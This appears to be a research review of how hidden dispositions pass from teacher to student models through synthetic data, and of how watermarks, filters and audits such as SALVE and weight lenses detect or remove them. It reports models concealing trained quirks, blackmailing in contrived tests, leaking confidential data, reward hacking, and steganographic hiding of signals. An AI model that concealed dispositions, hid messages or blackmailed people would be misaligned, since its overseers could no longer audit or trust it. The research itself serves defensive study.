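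There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary text would carry such a disposition. If a teacher misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 100,000 answers have only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Sixteen million answers would contain about 16, and a filter might catch them. Bruce Lee, the first author of the unlearning paper, argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a fresh student of a deceptive model learns "what the teacher is pretending to be". In his account, a network mostly interpolates between its training examples. If the teacher's outputs show only safe behavior, the student learns to cover that range and would have to extrapolate to reach the hidden behavior.

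Lee calls this account speculative, and it depends on the student not sharing the teacher's initial weights, which many students do. Tang and Yen's results also show that a harmful disposition can sometimes transfer between base models, although it may have been detectable in the wording of their teacher's outputs.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Prasanna and colleagues. Their 14 teachers came from AuditBench, a set of test models with secret quirks. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had learned one quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then learned to deny it. The students started from the ordinary Llama model and trained on the teachers' answers to everyday instructions, using the 20 highest token probabilities at each position. The researchers then asked teachers and students about themselves under three system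 prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees.

The teachers confessed their quirks in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint for each quirk. But the same procedure with an ordinary teacher produced confession rates of at most 1.5% for 12 of the quirks and 16.5% for the other two.

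For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and later declined. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these students first learned about the quirk and then, more slowly, learned to conceal it.

One of the teacher's quirks is that it becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. This escalation could not have appeared in the training data, because every example had just one answer. The students still described the quirk in more than 80% of answers under the most revealing prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. The teacher's single answers were already fairly peppy, which may have helped the students describe it.

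The researchers also tested sampled text alone. They had a model flag every answer that showed the quirk, removed those answers and trained new students on the rest. Confession rates were generally lower than when students were trained on probabilities, but filtering did not change the rates significantly. So sampled text can transmit information about a hidden quirk even without visible examples of it.

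Still, students confessed less often to quirks that their teachers rarely showed. The correlation between the confession rate and the logarithm of how often the quirk appeared in the data ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, depending on the system prompt. The examples that showed the quirk probably weren't the cause, since removing them changed little. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that quirks that appear often are also more prominent in the teacher's internal activations, where they can influence unrelated answers. If so, a disposition that appears only after a trigger should influence those answers less.

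Results from a second group of teachers, which learned concealment by a different method, fit this idea. Their students confessed in only 7% of answers, and a tool that translates activations into words found the quirk in these teachers far less often. But the students may have confessed so rarely because these teachers passed on a stronger habit of concealment.

How often the students confessed depended heavily on the base model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct confessed in 18% of answers after training on the same data as the 70B students, compared with 65% for the 70B students. Another 70B model with the same pretraining but different later training reached 63%. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained a student from another model family on their letter-counting teacher's outputs. The student scored 9.5% and its control 9.3%, although the student reached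 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

All of this evidence comes from proxies. A student that confesses to a quirk has information about it but may not act on it. The AuditBench teachers were also made by slightly modifying the weights their students start from, which probably makes transfer easier. And they conceal their quirks because they were trained to, whereas a scheming model would work out when it could misbehave safely. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably evades audits in this strategic way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues say they studied backdoors and cheating at chess because scheming and secret loyalties are hard to elicit and measure.

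If a student did pick up such a disposition, ordinary tests might miss it there too. Askin and colleagues found that where a student is misaligned depends more on the kind of task its teacher was misaligned on than on the subject. A student of the flaw-planting assistant might therefore look harmless in conversations about the company and misbehave only when someone from that company asked it for code.

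## Deliberate hidden signals: steganography and watermarks

In the cases so far, traits passed without anyone encoding them, but people can also hide signals in text on purpose. Steganography means concealing a message in innocent-looking text for a receiver who knows how to read it, as in a letter where the first words of the lines spell out a meeting place. Subliminal learning looks similar, but it requires no intention, message or agreed code.

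Watermarking is a simple form of steganography. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will choose between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey", using a secret key and the preceding few words instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. The developer deliberately encodes this signal, but it conveys only that Claude was probably involved.

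A student trained on number lists from a teacher prompted to love owls acquires the preference as a side effect of learning to imitate the numbers, without decoding a hidden message. The lists do contain evidence of the teacher's system prompt. The shared base model could also be called a kind of key, since other models mostly fail to pick up the preference, but nobody agreed to use it as one.

Anyone who knows British English can recognize a phrase like "bin liners" without a key when it appears in a list by a teacher model with a strong preference for the United Kingdom. The phrase has an ordinary meaning and is only a faint clue to that preference, and the clue need not be deliberate.

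### How much a text can hide

Christian Cachin gave steganography an information-theoretic definition in 1998. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of ordinary texts, called cover texts, and $P_S$ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it, a system is $\varepsilon$-secure against an observer who only reads the texts if

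$$\mathrm{KL}(P_C\,\|\,P_S) < \varepsilon$$

Suppose a text is equally likely to contain a hidden message or not. If the divergence for the whole text is 0.001 nats, an observer will guess correctly at most 51.1% of the time. If the divergence is zero, the system is perfectly secure, meaning no test does better than chance.

Perfect security is possible because a sender can replace one random choice with another. Suppose a source produces independent letters, each A or B. The pairs AB and BA are equally likely, however common each letter is. The sender draws two letters and sends AA or BB unchanged. If the letters differ, the sender sends AB to encode a 0 or BA to encode a 1. As long as the message looks like coin flips, which encryption can ensure, every pair is exactly as common as before.

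*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends this idea to longer blocks and to sources with a finite memory. If A and B are equally common, pairs of letters can hide 0.25 bits per letter, blocks of ten can hide up to 0.73, and blocks of a thousand can hide up to 0.99. The limit is 1 bit, the entropy of each letter.

A hidden message can only replace randomness already in the text, so the text's entropy limits how long the message can be. In Anthropic's example, the only right word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry any of the message. Computer code also leaves little room for a hidden message. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that a message of $\ell$ bits takes about $\ell/h$ tokens if the text has an entropy of $h$ bits per token and the scheme leaves the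 text's distribution intact. The number lists from Qwen teachers had an entropy of about 0.41 nats, or 0.59 bits, per token, so a 128-bit message would need about 216 tokens.

### Opposite aims

A trait passes to a student because the distribution of the teacher's text has changed, which a secret message should avoid. If a model hides perfectly secure messages in its texts, using a fresh key each time, and a copy of that model trains on them, the average gradient is zero because the texts follow the distribution the copy already has. By contrast, anyone able to run the model with and without the cat-loving teacher's prompt could detect the prompt from a few dozen tokens of the teacher's number lists.

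Many watermarks combine the two. In the Gumbel-max scheme, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) build on in *TextSeal*, the key and the last few tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next token $v$. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for the token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and an $R$ of 0.7, and "grey" has 40% and 0.9. The values are 0.55 and 0.77, so the software picks "grey". Across all possible keys, "overcast" would still win exactly 60% of the time. The scheme is distortion-free in this sense.

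But a provider uses the same key for a long time, so the same tokens get high values of $R$ whenever the same few words come up. This changes the distribution of the text the student sees, and a student that trains on enough of it can learn to favor those tokens.

Such a watermark comes from how the software picks tokens, so a student can learn it from sampled text but not from the teacher's original next-token probabilities. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore trained soft-label students on the probabilities after watermarking, and compared them with students trained on sampled text. Llama 2 7B was both teacher and student, and each kind of student was trained on about 164 million tokens. Both kinds learned the stronger watermarks, with a median p-value below 0.0001 for 200-token texts. (A p-value is the probability of a result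 at least that strong if the text had no watermark.) Both kinds needed more data to learn watermarks that distorted the text less.

### Tracing a watermark into a student

Watermarks are the best-measured deliberate signal that survives training on sampled text, because whoever holds the key knows what to look for. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call a text radioactive if a model trained on it retains a detectable trace. Their teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. At each position, the watermarking software used the key and the previous two tokens to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", then added 3 to the logits of green tokens, which multiplies their odds by about 20. The student, Llama-1-7B, had been pretrained on different data from the teacher.

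The researchers varied the watermarked share of the training data and tested the student for traces of the watermark. With access to the student's weights and newly generated watermarked text, they got a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when 5% of the data was watermarked. With only the student's answers, they needed about 10%. If they had kept the text they sent to the student's developer, 1% was enough, even without the weights.

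These p-values measure the strength of the evidence, so a very small one can come from a tiny effect. The test with access to the weights scored 225,000 tokens, so a p-value of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to about 25.4% green tokens instead of the expected 25%. When all the training data was watermarked, a test on 10,000 tokens gave a p-value of about $10^{-32}$, or roughly 30% green. The teacher's own text, with a p-value of $10^{-6}$ for 100 tokens, must have been about 46% green. This suggests that the student picked up around a quarter of the teacher's excess over 25%, although the tests differ somewhat, since the student's score comes from its most likely next tokens and the teacher's from sampled text.

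The student learns the watermark as many small rules, one for each combination of preceding tokens, and it can learn only the rules that come up often enough. When the key used one preceding token, 30,000 tokens of the student's text gave a p-value of about $10^{-44}$. The p-value rose to $10^{-10}$ with two preceding tokens and to 0.04 with four, even though the watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text. In another test, further training on human-written text weakened the trace, raising the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, but did not erase it.

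### What paraphrasing removes

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well an inherited watermark survives paraphrasing of the training data. They had GLM-4-9b-chat write 200,000 questions and answers with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude. They then trained Llama-7B on either the original text or a version rewritten by Dipper, a paraphrasing model. The table gives the median p-values for the student's output.

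| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Student tokens per test | Original text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0 | 3,000 | $3 \times 10^{-81}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Green list | 1 | 30,000 | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Green list | 2 | 1,000,000 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.015 |
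| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Paraphrasing removed most of the evidence of the watermark in every case, and all of it in some. This makes sense because the watermark depends on exact token sequences, which paraphrasing breaks up.

Paraphrasing also removed between 44% and 84% of the student's improvement on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10. The student rose from 2.64 to between 3.86 and 4.24 after training on the original text, but only to between 2.90 and 3.40 after training on paraphrases. A better paraphraser might preserve more of the improvement.

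Mixing teachers also weakened the trace. When half the data came from a teacher with one green-list key and half from one with the opposite key, the p-value rose from $4 \times 10^{-28}$ to 0.28. Different random keys also partly cancel out. A disposition that several teachers share should instead add up.

### Newer measurements

How much SynthID-Text appears to pass to students depends on the test. The last row of the table shows hardly any transfer, but *TextSeal* reports a more sensitive test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 2,000 to 2,400 math solutions from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then fed those solutions back to it and checked its most likely token at each position. All three watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text, had clearly passed to the student, with a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-110}$ for TextSeal. This test requires the student's weights and the exact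 training text.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a student learned from watermarked text, using only the student's answers. The test calculates how training on those answers would change the weights of a separate, clean model. It repeats the calculation for teacher text written with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the directions that clean models have in common. If the student learned from the watermarked text, the weight change for the real key should match the change for the student's answers better than those for the decoys do.

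The researchers tried this on 1,200 students per watermark setting, covering 24 student models from six families. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the key used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. The older test by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two settings. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the math. Sampling the teacher at a lower temperature made the watermark harder to detect, as expected from the entropy limit. With three preceding tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection fell from 99% at temperature 1 to 51% at 0.5.

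### How a watermark differs from a trait

A deliberate watermark passes easily between base models because its rules concern tokens that appear in the text, whereas a teacher's preference carried unintentionally by number lists mostly does not. In this respect a watermark is more like a faint trace of meaning in the text, although it carries no meaning itself.

However, watermarks are much harder to detect in students when the prompts differ from the training data. Chang and colleagues trained students on one collection of math problems. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, with three preceding tokens, they detected 83% of students on new problems from the same collection, 10% on grade-school math, 4% on code and 1% on chat. By contrast, Tang and Yen trained students on science answers, and those students then made different decisions about risks to people.

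LoRA rank also seems to affect watermarks and preferences differently. In the same study, watermark detection rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512, while animal preferences transferred best at low ranks when there were 10,000 examples. One plausible reason is that a preference can be a single direction in the model's activations, while a watermark consists of thousands of separate rules and takes more capacity to store. Differences in learning rate and data could also explain some of the gap.

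A deliberate mark can itself be a small disposition. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own solutions and gave them only scores from a judge model. The judge raised or lowered the score of a good enough solution by 5% of the scale, depending on which of two acceptable features it had, such as top-down or bottom-up programming. When students had a single feature to learn, they shifted toward the favored version by 6 to 65 percentage points more than students of an ordinary judge. When they had four solution strategies to learn at once, the shift was 9 to 19 points on problems from other datasets. Unlike a text watermark, this mark carried over to new problems, probably because it was a preference about how to solve them.

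### Signals hidden by people and by models

People can also use data that looks unrelated to pass on something harmful. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned teacher produce creative writing and code, filtered the results and trained aligned students on them. The students acquired the targeted social biases and largely kept their general abilities. In *Subliminal Steering*, the researchers trained a steering vector for a chosen bias, and the bias passed to students far more reliably than one from a system prompt. In both cases the researchers intended the transfer, while the teachers simply wrote text in the state the researchers had put them in.

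None of this is evidence that models intentionally hide signals in training data. To show that, researchers would have to tell a teacher model that its text will train a student, and find that this text moves the student toward the teacher's preferences more than the teacher's normal text does. A strong effect on the student would not be enough without that comparison, because a teacher can pass on a disposition without trying.

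Such a model would also have a harder time keeping its signal secret than someone hiding a message in text. To change a student's behavior, it would have to change the distribution of its text, while a perfectly secure hidden message leaves that distribution unchanged. Watermarks show that a student can learn a change that is practically undetectable without the key. But students learn a pattern of word choices from watermarks, and this has not been shown to affect their values.

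## What this means for cleaning synthetic corpora

Developers usually clean a synthetic corpus with a filter. A word list, a classifier or another language model checks each example, and the developer deletes whatever looks bad. The reasoning is simple: a student learns from its examples, so without the bad examples it should not learn the bad behavior. This depends on four premises:

1. The disposition sits in particular examples, and the rest of the corpus is free of it.
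2. A filter can find those examples.
3. Deleting them deletes the signal.
4. In the situations that the deleted examples covered, the student does something harmless.

All four may hold for a corpus in which a few answers are openly toxic, but any of them can fail when a disposition comes from the teacher.

### Where the disposition sits

No number list mentions owls, so there are no bad examples to delete. Something similar happens with more realistic data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) used records of AI agents at work, each a series of tool calls such as fetching and analyzing students' submissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 of these records under instructions that called for some harmful steps, such as killing another agent's process. The same model made a second dataset by deleting the harmful steps and all references to their results, and a third by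 writing harmless records from scratch.

Dixit trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each dataset and tested how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated job.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's harmful records, harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
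| Gemini's harmful records, complete | 24.9% |

The harmful records raised the leaking rate 9.4 points above the rate for Gemini's harmless ones, and filtering removed only 0.3 of those points. Dixit concludes that the disposition is spread throughout the record. The tools listed in each record's opening message may explain part of the gap more simply. The filter was instructed to keep that message, and the harmful records were supposed to include resource-monitoring tools that the harmless ones did not need. The rates also come from a single test scenario, and the models never schemed in a separate set of tests.

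Related evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that removing the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the later misalignment. Dixit reports that Taylor and colleagues (2025) collected examples of gaming a score in low-stakes tasks, filtered out harmful answers, and trained models on the rest, and that the models still became misaligned on unrelated questions.

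### Whether a filter can find it

Some corpora contain telltale examples, such as the party list with "bin liners" on it. But even when the flaw is in the meaning of the text, it is hard to judge what training on it will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some of which consisted of flawed answers that a safety monitor had missed, and recorded which of 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy, became significantly more common. The researchers then asked leading AI models to predict these outcomes from the data.

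The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a case where the failure appeared above one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Models that read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more elaborate system scored 0.80. It uses an AI auditor to search the whole dataset and rate how strongly the data pushes toward misbehavior, then applies a simple formula to combine the ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the model already was to it. On a test set balanced between the two outcomes, this system was wrong about 30% of the time.

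Chen and colleagues also used its ratings to delete examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. The resulting models mostly did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehavior but showed little benefit in an open-ended audit.

Reading the examples may be the wrong way to filter them. If training adds up many small pushes, the filter should measure how far each example pushes the student toward the trait, which may have little to do with the example's subject. Suppose the pushes are normally distributed with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. A filter that could measure them would only have to delete the top 0.7% of examples to bring the average to zero. Long and Paulo's elephant experiment, which intervened only by leaving out certain random numbers, suggests that such selection can have a large effect.

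A developer has to know the trait to measure how strongly each example pushes a model toward it. The examples that matter can also look ordinary. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a filter that uses gradients to find data that makes a model less safe. The filter tended to remove clean arithmetic and simple coding tasks and keep more elaborate problems. Knowing the trait isn't always enough. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a planted trait survived 11 data-level defenses.

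### Dropping answers or replacing them

What happens after a successful deletion is the subject of an informal study from June 2026 by the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team had noticed that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, and looked for the cause in three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test asks it to summarize 800 documents with dates in that year.
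- Blackmail: the model blackmails someone in a test scenario that the team itself calls highly contrived.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A grader scores the intensity from 0 to 10.

The team trained the pretrained model behind Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. They used four sets of answers to the same prompts. The set in Olmo's own data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

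Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. They persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it trained on the answers from Olmo's data. Among the students of Gemini, Kimi and GLM, rates were higher where the teacher's own rate was higher. Negative emotion depended mainly on the prompts. It fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and it made little difference which teacher had answered them. The team did not determine whether Gemini's prompts leave the right reaction to criticism unspecified or whether they provoke frustrated answers that the student then imitates.

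The team then looked for the answers responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The team tried four combinations for each group. The table shows the results for date confusion and the prompts with dates. Blackmail and the role-play prompts followed the same pattern.

| The 734 prompts with dates | The other prompts | Date confusion |
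|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |

Although 7% of the answers were enough to produce the trait, dropping them had almost no effect. This makes sense if the trait is also present, more faintly, in the rest of Gemini's answers. A student with no examples about dates has to generalize from those other answers, and it ends up behaving like Gemini. If it instead sees another model handle dates normally, it can copy that model. Deletion therefore fails here because it leaves the student without examples about dates, even though the filter found the right ones to remove.

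Blackmail transferred more easily than date confusion. The student blackmailed more even when only 89 of the 10,000 answers came from Gemini, all to prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused. In random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while a smaller share seemed to be enough to transfer blackmail. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that the student acquires this tendency.

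The team doubts that this is subliminal learning, partly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights. This is a good reason but not a conclusive one, since traits do sometimes pass weakly between different base models through number lists. The students also did not simply copy their teachers, showing less date confusion but more blackmail. The blackmail result is the stronger evidence, because students in this research normally fall short of their teachers, and copying is a harder explanation to defend when a student exceeds its teacher. The traits seem more likely to have passed through faint meaning in the answers, though the team could not say which features of the text were responsible.

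A later replication with open models used students from a different family than the teacher, and 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo distribution. The first teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test. The student, Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training and 25.8% afterwards. Dropping the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut it to 8.7%. The behavior did not transfer at all to another student, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B.

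The replication also covered a trait with practically no bad examples to remove. Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts when asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen. A filter for China-related content flagged only 4 of its 20,000 answers. A Llama student that denied about 1% of the facts before training denied about 35% after training on the remaining answers, a transfer ratio of roughly 0.8. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to around 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's own answers raised it to 48%.

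In the replication, negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen student, whereas in Google DeepMind's study the choice of teacher hardly affected this trait. Gemma 3's answers are unusually despondent, which may explain the difference. Most of the student's outbursts were mild, but a stricter filter that deleted twice as many answers only lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, which is within the variation between training runs.

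### Other ways to clean a corpus

Replacing answers with another teacher's works better than dropping them, but the developer has to guess which prompts matter, and the link between blackmail and role-play was not obvious in advance. The new teacher's answers also carry its own habits and skills, and a strong model is not always a good teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a benchmark. The lowest-scoring student was trained on answers from Kimi K3, the strongest teacher, which scored 27.0.

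Mixing several teachers dilutes whatever is peculiar to one of them. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, go further and keep only what the sources have in common. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each source's data, then have the copies jointly write new answers to all the prompts. A fresh student trains on these answers. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any copy gives it, and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one source has raised a token from 5% to 30% and another has left it at 5%. Averaging would give 17.5%, but the minimum is 5%, so the first source cannot push the token up alone.

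Narang and colleagues' method suppressed preferences for pandas and eagles that came from number lists, while the student kept a habit that both sources taught, ending its answers with a joke. In a more practical test, the method reduced unsafe medical advice and preserved the student's ability to classify users' requests. It assumes that the developer knows which source each example came from and that more sources teach the wanted skill than any one unwanted trait. The second assumption is doubtful for synthetic corpora, because five vendors may all have used the same teacher model, and the method would then treat that teacher's dispositions as consensus.

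Developers can also screen the teacher before it writes anything. Teachers differ, and in Dixit's experiment Claude's harmless records led to less leaking than Gemini's, even though both models had the same tasks and instructions. Screening can miss a disposition that needs a trigger, but sampled text may not transmit such a disposition well either. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also suggests this for backdoors. However, the paper finds that behavior acquired by training on a benchmark can pass through number lists, and it recommends checking where data came from as well as what it contains.

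Realigning the student afterwards has a drawback too. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the preference training that repaired Granite also made it more cautious when only property was at stake. The harm-accepting teacher's student chose the practical option in 92.7% of those scenarios before the training and 75.4% after it.

The table compares these options with some that earlier experiments tested.

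| Option | Evidence | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Deleting harmful steps changed leaking from 24.9% to 24.6% (Dixit) | Low | Misses traits spread through ordinary text |
| Rewriting by another model | The two teachers' students still differed in all nine combinations (Tang and Yen) | One more pass over the corpus | The rewriter can add its own dispositions |
| Mixing teachers by consensus | Suppressed two animal preferences (Narang and colleagues) | One fine-tuned model per source | Keeps any trait that the sources share |
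| Replacing answers | Blackmail fell from 25.8% to 8.7% in the replication | Low if few prompts matter | The developer must guess which prompts |
| Masking divergence tokens | Removed 59% of the teachers' effect in one student and 29% in another (Tang and Yen) | Requires predictions from two teachers | Requires a contrasting teacher for comparison |
| Student from another base model | Removes most transfer through number lists | Restricts the choice of student | Ordinary prose still transmits traits |
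| Screening the teacher | Leaking was 11.0% with Claude's records and 15.5% with Gemini's (Dixit) | One set of tests per teacher | Misses rare or concealed behavior |
| Realigning afterwards | An aligned teacher's probabilities cut misaligned answers from 75.3% to 3.3% (Askin and colleagues) | More training, possible overcaution | Differences between teachers can persist |
| Auditing the student | The trait ranked first among 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*) | Requires the weights | Mostly tested on simple preferences |

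Most of these methods help little if the developer doesn't know what trait to expect. Consensus between sources doesn't require that knowledge, and neither do audits that search for the trait itself.

### Searching for the prompt behind the data

One such audit works on the corpus, before any student trains on it, by looking for the prompt that best explains the data. The hard part is the search, because the number of possible prompts is astronomical. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method called SALVE, which does it in three steps:

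1. SALVE puts 128 adjustable vectors where the words of the system prompt would normally go. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains the vectors until the data becomes as probable as possible. The result is a "soft prompt", which works like an instruction but consists of numbers that match no actual words.
2. It asks the same model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model often puts the gist into plain English, though it sometimes falls back on a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.
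3. To make this reliable, it builds the answer one sentence at a time. It keeps four drafts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests how well all 64 versions predict 256 examples from the data. The best four go on to the next round.

On number lists from a cat-loving teacher, SALVE recovered a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods each failed to name the right animal in 20 attempts. Several found strings that predicted the data fairly well but were gibberish. An eighth method, which like SALVE puts a soft prompt into words but lacks the sentence-by-sentence search, succeeded 7 times.

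SALVE also named the animal when the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated numbers, as long as the mixture still changed a student's preference. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a more generic one that fit the data better.

The researchers also tried it on ordinary preference data, using 25,000 of 740,000 answer pairs that they had picked with Logit-Linear Selection to favor sycophancy or malice. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually guess the trait. Pairs chosen at random almost always led to generic prompts. Individual runs varied a lot, and one on the sycophancy data produced only a suggestion to be friendly and playful.

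The method requires a model whose weights the developer can run and compute gradients for, and a trait that can be expressed in words. In the letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the best system prompt barely improved the score, so a search over prompts would probably have missed what the student learned.

### Reading a trait from the weights

Inspecting a trained student's weights can reveal more than reading its answers. The "weight lens" in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares a student's LoRA updates with the directions that represent words inside the model.

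To find the direction for "cat", the researchers run the base model on phrases such as "This is a cat", average its activations at the last word, and subtract the average for all the other candidate words. They scale the result to length 1 and call it $\hat\tau_w$ for a word $w$. The word's score is then

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the LoRA addition to matrix $m$, and the sum covers the matrices that write into the model's running activations. A high score means that a large part of what training added points toward that word. The calculation does not involve the training data, and the student never has to answer a question.

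The researchers tested this on 30 student models trained on number lists from teachers that favored one of three animals or three colors. The teacher's favorite ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word came first. It was "kitten" for the students of cat-favoring teachers and "turquoise" for one student of a teal-favoring teacher.

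Asking the students was less informative than using the weight lens. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen relative to the base model, the trait came first for only 5 of the 30 students. The weight lens ranked it first among the same 30 options for 25 students.

Some word always ranks first, even for a student without any trait, so the score needs a baseline. The researchers used ten students of neutral teachers, and the top scores of students with a trait were almost perfectly distinguishable from theirs. A preference for cats or teal is easy to detect this way because a word for it exists, but there is no obvious word for a tendency to go ahead when a plan carries a 2% risk of injury.

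Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a method that does not require a list of words. They have one teacher write datasets for several tasks and train a copy of the base model on each. Every copy should acquire the teacher's trait to about the same degree, while the skills it learns depend on the task. They therefore estimate the direction in weight space along which the copies changed most consistently. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes across datasets, the estimate is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length 1.

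Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait's direction and by 7, 7 and 1 along the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 along the trait and 5 along the skill, so it points mostly toward the skill. The two movements are uncorrelated here, so applying $S^{-1}$ divides each average by the variance along that direction, which gives about 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill.

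The researchers tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from that task's student. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. When they moved a student along the same line, several times further than removal required, it began to mention its animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An auditor could use this to find out what an unknown direction represents.

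Egan and colleagues point out that the most consistent direction is not always a trait, so someone still has to interpret it. Their teachers also had the same system prompt in every task, which helps make the trait consistent. They have not tested backdoors or other conditional traits, which could be much less consistent across datasets.
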